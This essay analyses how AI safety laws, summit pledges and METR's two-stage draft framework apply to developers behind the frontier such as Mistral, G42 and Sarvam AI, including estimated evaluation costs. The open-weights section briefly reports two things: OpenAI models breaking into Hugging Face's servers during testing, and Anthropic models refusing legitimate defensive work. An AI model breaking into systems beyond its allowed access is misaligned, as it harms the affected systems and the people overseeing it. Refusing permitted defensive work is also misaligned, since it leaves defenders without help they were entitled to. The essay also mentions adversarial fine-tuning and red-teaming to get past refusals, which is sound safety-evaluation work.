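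California's law, SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026 and has a much higher cut-off. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains that a developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" if it has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and, together with its affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous year. The framework must describe the thresholds for identifying catastrophic capabilities, which the company chooses itself.

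SB 53 requires a company to review its framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025). If Naver had been subject to this rule, it would have had to justify dropping its three-month evaluations. However, the law firm ZwillGen points out that SB 53 leaves out the toughest parts of an earlier bill that the governor vetoed, including annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely.

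South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its safety duties apply to systems trained with at least 10^26 FLOP that also meet other conditions. The developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to respond to incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. The Act doesn't require the developer to publish a framework or set a capability threshold. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

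| Law | Training compute | Revenue | Required document | Who sees it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Above 10^25 FLOP, or by designation | No cut-off | Safety and Security Framework, for companies that follow the code | The Commission's AI Office, and sometimes the public in summary |
| California's SB 53 | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above $500 million | Frontier AI framework | The public |
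| South Korea's AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 FLOP, with other conditions | No cut-off for the safety duties | Report on risk management | The science ministry |

None of these laws seems to cover a Japanese, Indian or Russian developer at present. Sber comes closest. By the estimates above, training GigaChat 3 Ultra took 30% to 43% of the compute needed to reach the European threshold, but only 3% to 4% of that needed to reach the Californian and Korean ones. Sber and Rakuten both earn far more than $500 million a year, so revenue doesn't keep them out of SB 53.

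Noetra, the Japanese consortium, could be the first exception. Its planned 27,500 chips would reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days if each sustained about 4.7 × 10^14 operations per second, a realistic rate for new data-centre chips. SB 53 might then apply, depending on whose revenue counted as Noetra's.

The range of companies these laws cover could still change. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, says California still has to decide which companies such laws should cover and how detailed their frameworks should be. The report describes the law as a way to generate evidence. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the results, and government bodies check their claims. The checking is less developed than the disclosure because California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. New York and Illinois have adopted similar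 laws, but these also apply to large frontier developers, so more states are asking the same few companies for much the same document.

### Leading companies under the new laws

Legal deadlines have affected companies that already had frameworks. Anthropic now has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. The Future of Life Institute reports that the compliance document defines large-scale harm as an incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, similar to the legal definition in SB 53. OpenAI's voluntary framework sets a much higher threshold for severe harm, at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

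*OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that, shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI set out how its safety work matched the European code. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that these powers are less useful than they look because companies still partly decide what "safe" means and when they have tested enough. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make those choices visible without dictating them.

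The Commission has started with the leading developers. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that it has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) covers the first case. This is a sensible use of a new office's time, but it gives a developer behind the frontier little reason to expect similar questions.

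### Mistral

Of the developers behind the frontier, Mistral AI should have been the most likely to publish a framework under outside pressure, yet it still seems to have published none. The company is based in Paris, so it can't escape European law by leaving the market. It signed the Seoul commitments, and the summit at which frameworks were due took place in its home city. The European Commission (2025) also lists Mistral as a signatory of the Code of Practice.

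The law may not require one. The code's safety chapter concerns only providers of models with systemic risk, as the European Commission explains, and several much smaller companies signed the code too. Mistral's newest model, Large 4, has 1 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. By the formula 6 × N × D, Mistral would have needed about 34 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP:

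10^25 / (6 × 49 × 10^9) ≈ 3.4 × 10^13

That is more than double the 15.5 trillion that Moonshot used for Kimi K2. But the Act also counts compute for synthetic data and later training, and Mistral used a lot of reinforcement learning. Mistral also had enough hardware, since the 3,800 Nvidia Blackwell chips it trained the model on would reach 10^25 FLOP in 90 days at about 3.4 × 10^14 operations per second each. Mistral hasn't published a token count, so outsiders can't tell whether Large 4 is above the threshold.

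Mistral could also have written an unpublished framework. Under the code, a company gives its framework to the AI Office and publishes a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. If Mistral has done this, European law has produced a framework, but outsiders have no public promise against which to notice a breach.

Mistral did take precautions with Large 4. It released a preview on 6 October 2026 but held back the weights until the end of the month. Meanwhile, security companies, vetted partners and state authorities tested a version with less moderation and more hacking ability. Mistral reports that the final model refuses 96.6% of malicious hacking requests, more than any other open model Mistral measured. Users may be able to remove the refusals, as with any open-weight model.

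The timing of the tests also matters, because Mistral kept training the model for three weeks after the preview. In that time, the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, rose from 28% to 41%. Mistral still worked with security companies during those weeks and may have repeated the important tests. Under a good framework, Mistral would have said beforehand how large an improvement required new tests.

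Mistral would struggle to argue that Large 4 is too weak at hacking to need a threshold. It reports that the model solves 93% of Cybench, the set of hacking exercises on which CAISI recorded 73.5% for GPT-5. The two tests may have used different set-ups, but the gap is large. Mistral also says the model ranks among the top five in the world on an independent index of how well models find and fix security flaws.

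Mistral's customers are pressing it for something else. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Pierre Stock, a Mistral vice president, as saying that customers in regulated industries ask above all for "business continuity". They worry that an American company or government could cut off a closed model, as happened with Anthropic's models in June. Mistral also advertises that its model does defensive work that closed models refuse.

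There is a safety argument for open weights. In July 2026, during testing, OpenAI models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. When Hugging Face's staff tried to use Anthropic's models to respond, the models refused much of the work, so the staff switched to an open Chinese model. But a developer can meet defenders' need for capable models and still have a rule for when it will withhold weights. The rule could let vetted defenders have the model first, as Mistral did in October.

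Bad publicity hasn't led Mistral to publish a framework either. The Future of Life Institute ranked it last of nine companies, with a score of 0.33 out of 4.3, and said the company's leadership "consistently downplays" frontier risk. Mistral didn't answer the institute's survey. A low grade from an American nonprofit probably matters little to French ministries and banks that want a European supplier.

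### How the summit hosts recruited signatories

The British and South Korean governments gathered the Seoul signatories themselves, and the UK government announced that the two had "secured commitment" from 16 companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that eight of the 16 had already promised to give deeper access to their models before release, at the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. That first list was mostly Western, and the hosts widened it for Seoul to include Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute, among others.

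The earlier promise, made at Bletchley, set a poor precedent. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* notes that four major developers had agreed there to testing before release, but according to Politico, three of them had not provided access for this testing by April 2024. When the magazine asked whether voluntary commitments were enough, the British technology ministry replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". A company that signed in May 2024 could reasonably conclude that the hosts would not punish it for missing the deadline.

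There seems to be no public record of whether the hosts approached any Japanese or Indian company. Companies from those countries may be missing from the list because they refused, were never asked, or were still negotiating when the summit began. Not being invited would be a weaker excuse after the summit, since four companies joined then.

A government's participation didn't determine whether its companies signed. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists Japan among the countries whose leaders endorsed the summit's declaration, but no Japanese company signed the corporate pledge. Companies from China and the United Arab Emirates signed it, though neither country is on the leaders' list. India joined a broader statement by ministers on the second day, but no Indian company signed the pledge.

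The hosts probably looked for developers that had well-known general-purpose models and some interest in being seen beside OpenAI and Google. In May 2024, Mistral and Zhipu fit that description better than Preferred Networks or Sarvam AI. If the hosts did choose this way, the list of signatories partly reflects distance from the frontier, and the effect of not being invited is hard to separate from the effect of having weaker models.

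Russia, by contrast, took no part in either summit. Britain had imposed sanctions on Sber in 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, so a British minister could hardly have invited the bank to sign. Russian developers' absence from Seoul therefore doesn't show what they think of thresholds. Given the sanctions, foreign disapproval of a missing framework would also add little to their problems.

### The Chinese signatories

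METR counted all three Chinese signatories, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), MiniMax and 01.AI, among the companies that had not published a framework. None seems to have published one since, though the deadline passed nearly two years ago.

Z.ai cares somewhat about foreign opinion. It answered the Future of Life Institute's survey, while Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not, and the institute calls it more transparent than its Chinese peers. But Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba have also signed a competing set of AI safety commitments at home. These come from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry.

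The Chinese text includes some elements of such a framework. Signatories promise to define "realistic safety risk baselines", test their systems for security weaknesses, and strengthen their assessment of misuse in frontier fields. A company could keep these promises without publishing a threshold or naming a result that would stop a release. Z.ai may reasonably think it has met the standard its government cares about, although the institute's reviewers call deferring entirely to government guidance "complete passivity".

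European law could eventually matter more to these companies than the Seoul summit did. A Chinese developer that offers a systemic-risk model in Europe has the same duties as Mistral, even if it gives the weights away. But the European Commission would first have to learn how much compute was used to train the model, or designate it as a systemic risk on other grounds. So far the Commission has concentrated on American companies.

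### G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute

G42 published its framework on 6 February 2025, four days before the Paris summit. It sets thresholds for help with biological weapons and for automated cyberattacks, and G42 may later add autonomous operation and advanced manipulation. A model that reaches a threshold needs stronger safeguards, which are graded on two scales of four levels each.

G42 uses one scale for deployment and another for theft. At level 2 of the deployment scale, it monitors use in real time, filters prompts and looks for unusual behaviour. At level 3, it adds adversarial testing and releases the model in phases. On the theft scale, a model at level 1 could be suitable for open release, level 2 adds access controls, and level 3 adds encryption and requires several people to approve access. If G42 found that a model could automate serious cyberattacks, it could no longer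 treat the model as level 1 and post the weights online. Mistral's announcements include no definite consequence of this kind.

Under the framework, G42 also sets up a governance board and promises independent audits and annual transparency reports. It planned to move from setting up governance to continuous improvement by February 2026.

G42 credits METR and SaferAI for help with its framework. SaferAI's founder, Campos (2025), writes in *The EU Code of Practice* that SaferAI "co-wrote" the document. This help explains the framework's quality better than it explains G42's decision to have one, because METR offers support to any frontier developer considering a policy, and the other signatories could have asked for it.

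Some observers suspect that G42 wanted to reassure Americans, and there is circumstantial evidence for this. Since late 2023, American companies have needed a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to the United Arab Emirates. In April 2024, a month before the Seoul summit, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in a deal that included binding security assurances to the American and Emirati governments. In its coverage of the framework, Fast Company Middle East lists Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm as G42's partners. G42 therefore depended on American companies for chips and investment and on American officials for export licences, and a policy on protecting model weights would help to show that it could be trusted with sensitive technology.

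However, no public licence or contract is known to require the framework. American officials worried mainly that chips or technology would reach China, and a test for biological weapons doesn't address that. The Seoul deadline explains the date at least as well, since Meta, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon all published frameworks within about a week of G42. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, gave a general explanation, saying that AI's power brings responsibility and that the framework reflects a "commitment to AI safety" (MEA Tech Watch's *G42 Publishes Frontier AI Safety Framework to Guide Responsible AI Development*).

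The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre also in Abu Dhabi, signed at Seoul on the same day as G42 and faced the same American rules on chips, but METR still listed it in December 2025 as not having published a framework. Its models weren't obviously weaker than G42's. It trained Falcon 180B, released in 2023, on 3.5 trillion tokens, which works out at about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, while G42's Arabic Jais models had at most 70 billion parameters.

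So the export rules can't be the whole explanation. The two organisations differ in their ties to American business. G42 has Microsoft as an investor and sells computing power to other companies, whereas the institute mainly does research. They also release models differently. The institute is known for giving away the Falcon weights, and if it copied G42's security scale, it might have to withhold the weights of a dangerous model. With only two organisations to compare, either difference could have been decisive.

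### Which kinds of pressure worked

Reputational pressure worked best when it was tied to a deadline. The Paris summit very likely helped prompt the cluster of frameworks published in early February 2025, but the effect faded quickly. Ten months later, six signatories had still published nothing, and there is no sign that being named on METR's list or failing the Future of Life Institute's index changed their minds.

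Developers based in summit host countries didn't reliably adopt frameworks. In South Korea, Naver published one within a month of the Seoul summit, and Samsung produced one for devices. In France, Mistral had not published one by the Paris summit. Naver has since replaced its framework with one for services, citing Korea's AI Basic Act among its reasons. That law doesn't require public thresholds, and it may have moved Naver further from the Seoul model.

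Legal requirements have had the most detailed effects, but almost entirely on companies that already had frameworks. Mistral may be below the 10^25 FLOP threshold or may have complied in private, so it would be wrong to conclude from its case that the law doesn't work. A better test would be a developer that is clearly above the threshold, has never written a framework and receives a formal demand from the Commission, but no such case is public yet.

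The evidence that companies adopt frameworks when a trade partner can withhold something they need is more suggestive than the evidence for laws or summits, but also thinner. G42 is the only non-American signatory with capability thresholds, and it depended more visibly on American approval than the other non-American signatories did. A threat to withhold access also has to come with a condition that the company can meet. When the United States cut off Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, foreign governments turned to domestic models because no safety framework would have restored access.

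These results suggest that an invitation alone would not do much in Japan or India. If their developers behaved like the other non-American signatories, about one in three would publish something and one in nine would set thresholds. Even that may be optimistic, because the signatories had at least agreed to try. As a funder, Japan could ask for more. It plans to put about US$6 billion into Noetra's model and could make part of the money conditional on published thresholds and test results. Noetra would then have a deadline and funding to lose, years before it was likely to face any fine under the draft Japanese law.

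## What a framework would cost a developer behind the frontier

Most developers behind the frontier have far less than Noetra's US$6 billion, and they may lack the money, staff and expertise for a safety framework. This is also an inference. SB Intuitions seems to have come closest to saying so when it asked Japan's government not to burden companies excessively, but that request was about disclosure, not testing.

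Full evaluations can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and need specialists in biology and hacking, so cost is a plausible reason that developers behind the frontier don't run them. It is a poor explanation for why they skip the cheap tests a framework can start with, because some of them already run similar tests to advertise their models.

### The two stages of METR's draft

The cheapest serious version is the *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, which METR wrote as a template with blanks for the company to fill in. In stage one, the company treats its models as safe from causing a catastrophe as long as three conditions hold:

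1. The model scores below a cap on every general test the company has chosen, such as tests of academic knowledge or mathematics.
2. It scores below a cap on every one of a few cheap tests related to danger. METR suggests questions about laboratory protocols, a search for vulnerabilities in code, and programming problems as a proxy for AI research. These caps should be well below the scores of human experts and of leading models from early 2024.
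3. The company hasn't specially trained the model on chemical or biological data, such as DNA sequences.

The company publishes the scores with each release. Every three to six months it also gives an outside auditor its scores and a forecast of when its models will pass the caps, based on how scores have risen with training compute.

Failing any one condition starts stage two, in which the company fully evaluates the model. It repeats the evaluation at least every six months to account for improvements from post-training. It also repeats it for any model with at least four times the effective compute (training compute adjusted for more efficient methods) of the last one it evaluated. Sarvam-105B took about 7.4 × 10^23 FLOP, so a successor trained with the same methods would need a new evaluation at about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly what Moonshot used for Kimi K2.

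In a full evaluation, testers look for a task that any dangerous model could do but this one can't, even after serious effort, which may include fine-tuning it to attempt harmful tasks. Failure on one such task can be strong evidence that the model lacks the dangerous ability. If the testers can't rule the ability out, the company has to add safeguards or halt. It must protect the model's weights against most criminal groups and insiders if the ability is helping with chemical or biological weapons, and against the best state hackers if it is automating AI research. If the company can't confirm that its security is adequate within four weeks of starting the evaluation, it must stop frontier development until it can.

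METR warns that the second stage may not be adequate for companies developing the most advanced models. The template's main purpose is stage one.

### Sarvam-105B under the draft

Sarvam-105B is a good test case because Sarvam AI trained it from scratch and published many of its scores in *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*. METR leaves the caps blank but asks for numbers conservatively below the state of the art in early 2024. The caps in this table are illustrative, and each is somewhat below a score that METR lists for a leading 2024 model.

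| Test | 2024 reference score | Illustrative cap | Sarvam-105B | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 85.7% (GPT-4o) | 80% | 90.6% | Above the cap |
| MATH (competition problems) | 76.6% (GPT-4o) | 70% | 98.6%, on a 500-problem version | Above the cap |
| SimpleQA (factual recall) | 39.0% (GPT-4o) | 25% | None found | Unknown |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 57.4% (GPT-4o) | 45% | None found | Unknown |
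| eyeballvul (software vulnerabilities) | 14.1% (Claude 3 Opus) | 10% | None found | Unknown |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 48.8% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 40% | 71.7%, on a later version | Above the cap |

Sarvam-105B exceeds three caps, and exceeding one is enough to put it in stage two. The exact caps don't affect this result, since the model also beats all three reference scores. The LiveCodeBench comparison is rough because the two versions contain different problems, but a gap of 23 points is large. The condition about special training probably holds, because Sarvam AI lists code, web text, mathematics, multilingual text and "specialized knowledge" among its training data, and nothing suggests that the data included biological sequences.

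A developer that took the draft literally in 2026 would skip the cheap stage and go straight to audits, full evaluations and conditions for halting, which is odd for a model well behind the frontier.

### Updating the caps

METR's template lets a company change its caps if a committee approves two weeks in advance. Raising the cap on MMLU would achieve little, because OpenAI's o1 scored 91.8% in 2024 and Sarvam-105B is already within 1.2 points of that. The company would have to switch to tests that still separate weak models from strong ones.

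Sarvam-105B looks much weaker on such tests. Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) gives it 18 points on an index of general ability, against 33 for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. It scored 1.5% on the command-line test TerminalBench Hard, while GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese model of about the same size, scored 20.5%. If the caps were 25 points and 5%, Sarvam-105B would be well below both, and it would be in stage one provisionally until somebody ran the biology and hacking tests.

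Caps that rose with the frontier would be a relative rule, so it would be better to tie them to a model that someone has tested thoroughly and found to be below a dangerous level.

gpt-oss-120b is the obvious choice. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how the company imitated an attacker with expertise and plenty of computing power. It trained the model to comply with harmful requests, then trained one version further on biology and another on hacking. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that neither version reached the High threshold. In Sarvam AI's own comparison, gpt-oss-120b scores 90.0% on MMLU and 80.1% on a set of graduate-level science questions, and Sarvam-105B scores 90.6% and 78.7%. METR's draft sometimes allows a company to argue that its model lacks an ability by comparing its general capabilities with those of a model that others have already evaluated,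 so Sarvam could borrow much of OpenAI's work for nothing.

I would not be proper to borrow all of it.

OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material out of gpt-oss-120b's training data, and Sarvam AI does not report doing the same, so two models with the same general scores could perform quite differently on virology. OpenAI's biology results also depended on the test. Every model it tested beat a strong PhD-level score of 63% on a set of questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, but none reached the equivalent score of 36.4% on a newer set about errors in real experiments. Sarvam would still need to give both models the same biology test.

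METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a later template for frontier developers, gives an upper limit to go with this lower one. It presumes that a model is dangerous if it does about as well on biology tests as Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent or Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, unless new evidence, such as a laboratory trial, indicates otherwise. Hong and colleagues have since run such a trial. A developer could cite the null result to justify setting its cap nearer that level, but not to justify having no cap.

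Any classification also goes out of date. On 22 November 2026 Sarvam AI released an upgraded model, Sarvam-105B-1711, which it now uses in place of the old one. Kanchwala reports in *India's Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model* that the new model was better at using tools in the company's internal tests. Better tool use could raise the 1.5% score on command-line work, so the company can't rely on the old score to decide which stage the new model belongs in.

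### The price of stage one

Sarvam charges 25 rupees per million output tokens. The question-and-answer tests in the table contain roughly 20,000 questions between them. If the model wrote 5,000 tokens for each question and the company ran everything eight times, the bill at Sarvam's own price would be:

20,000 × 5,000 × 8 = 800 million tokens, or 20,000 rupees

That is less than $250. A company could spend even less on an initial evaluation by using fewer questions. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that researchers have cut the MMLU benchmark from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%.

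Agent tests, in which the model takes many steps with tools, cost more. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026) describes running 9 models on 9 such tests for about $40,000, or roughly $500 per model per test. METR suggests GAIA, a test of general assistants, and RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. One run of GAIA costs up to $2,829, and one run of RE-Bench uses up to $840 of chip time. Eight runs of each would cost at most about $29,000, plus the model's tokens on RE-Bench.

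Repeated test runs are worth paying for because an attacker may need only one success. OpenAI ran gpt-oss-120b 16 times on each hacking challenge and reported how often the model would solve a challenge within 12 attempts.

Even $29,000 is a small expense for a company of Sarvam's size. *Sarvam AI Launches 30B & 105B Models, Claims Edge Over Global Rivals* reports that Sarvam secured subsidies for 4,096 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At $2.50 per chip per hour, they cost about $10,000 an hour before any discount, so the agent tests would cost about the same as running those chips for three hours.

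Staff time is probably the larger expense, but Sarvam already has people who do this kind of work. Before it released the model, it ran MMLU, LiveCodeBench and a version of MATH, which are three of the tests METR suggests. It also used automated red-teaming to find prompts that got past the model's refusals. To complete stage one, it would have to add a biology test and a hacking test, choose the caps, and pay an outside auditor two to four times a year.

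### The price of stage two

METR's draft gives no prices for full evaluations, so the estimates below combine known prices and study sizes with assumptions about pay and scale.

| Item | Assumed size | Cost | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent tests | Eight runs of GAIA and RE-Bench | Up to $29,000 | Published prices |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 64 H100 chips for two weeks | $54,000 | Published chip price, assumed size |
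| Expert red-teaming | 1,000 hours at $150 an hour | $150,000 | Assumed |
| Trial with novices | 153 people for eight weeks, at 20 hours a week and $20 an hour | $490,000 in pay alone | Size of the trial by Hong and colleagues, assumed hours and pay |
| Four-week halt | 4,096 idle H100 chips | Up to $6.9 million | Published chip price |

Without the trial or a halt, one evaluation would cost about $230,000, and running one every six months would cost about $460,000 a year. For comparison, if each H100 sustained 4 × 10^14 operations per second, the chip time for Sarvam-105B's main training run would have cost about $1.3 million. Sarvam could afford the evaluations, but they would be a noticeable expense.

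A company that only adapts a foreign model is in a much worse position, because an evaluation costs almost as much for a small training run as for a large one. The same method puts the cost of training T-Tech's first T-pro at about $49,000, and a full evaluation would have cost more than four times as much.

Frontier developers pay more for evaluations because they test new capabilities. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* estimates that testing these thoroughly and on time costs perhaps millions of dollars a year, and says that models with the same capabilities soon become much cheaper to run. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) also finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen remarkably fast. A developer a year or two behind can therefore run the same tests for less. It can also reuse the human scores that OpenAI obtained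 from 19 PhD scientists on one biology test and 12 on another. However, the cost of hiring expert red-teamers doesn't fall as models get cheaper.

The developer of a weak model may not need the expensive evaluations. METR lets companies replace the suggested evaluations with easier tasks that any dangerous model could do. If Sarvam-105B still failed almost every command-line task after fine-tuning and with better tools, that would be good evidence that it couldn't attack a well-defended network, and Sarvam could skip a longer hacking evaluation. A trial with novices is worth paying for only if the model does well on the cheaper biology tests.

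Security could cost a developer nothing extra or a great deal, depending on how capable its model is. METR's 2025 template requires security measures only for models at least as capable as some available open-weight model. Sarvam-105B ranks below several open-weight models on Artificial Analysis' index. A developer would need protection against state hackers only if its model could automate AI research, and a developer with such a model would be unlikely to be small or behind the frontier.

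The possible halt is the most expensive item and the hardest to budget for. The $6.9 million is an upper limit, since the company could use the chips to serve customers or rent them out during a halt. But a cautious finance director might well object more to an open-ended promise to stop than to the price of any test.

### Outside help

It is unclear what the Japanese and Indian AI safety institutes can currently test. Japan's institute would get its testing role from a bill that hasn't reached parliament, and India was still debating in 2024 whether to create one.

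Even the American institute, CAISI, has limited means. IFP, an American think tank, puts its operating budget at $15 million and estimates that it would need at least $84 million a year to do everything the government has asked of it on AI readiness. CAISI and its British counterpart have still tested several Chinese models for hacking ability. A smaller institute that tested two or three domestic models a year would need far less than $84 million, and one team of biologists could serve every developer in the country.

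Private evaluators can already do much of the specialist work. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, tested gpt-oss-120b with question sets, biological design tasks and manual red-teaming. It also supplied OpenAI with 350 unpublished questions on virology experiments. Irregular does similar work on hacking, and METR and SaferAI can help draft the framework.

Outside reviewers also improve the tests. METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang made 22 recommendations on OpenAI's adversarial fine-tuning method, and OpenAI acted on 11. One result was a new biology test that couldn't have been in the model's training data. A small developer working alone would be more likely to make the mistakes these reviewers caught.

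Shared test sets are the cheapest help for a developer behind the frontier. ProtocolQA, BioLP-Bench (which also covers laboratory protocols), eyeballvul and Cybench are all public, so a developer can run them without permission. But public questions may be in a model's training data, which would inflate its score. For a safety cap, this error is at least on the side of caution. Some of the best biology questions are private, so a developer would need the questions' owner to run the test.

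### Whether anyone has used the draft

No developer is known to have adopted METR's draft. METR's *Published company policies* names no adopter and describes the templates as "illustrative only". A company could have used the text privately or without credit, so the lack of a named adopter is weak evidence that nobody has used it.

The start-up Magic's 2024 policy requires a full set of dangerous-capability tests when a model scores above 50% on LiveCodeBench. Sarvam-105B would need the full tests under this rule. Magic was a small company, so lack of money doesn't prevent a developer from writing a two-stage policy like this one.

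Cost doesn't explain why a developer like Sarvam lacks stage one, because the missing tests are cheap and the company already runs and publishes comparable ones. Cost could explain why companies that adapt foreign models on small budgets lack stage two, and perhaps why Sarvam does too, if it expected to need human trials or a halt. The draft's old reference scores add to this deterrent, because a developer that follows them meets the expensive stage first. METR could remove much of the deterrent by replacing the 2024 scores with those of a model that has already been through a full evaluation, such as gpt-oss-120b.
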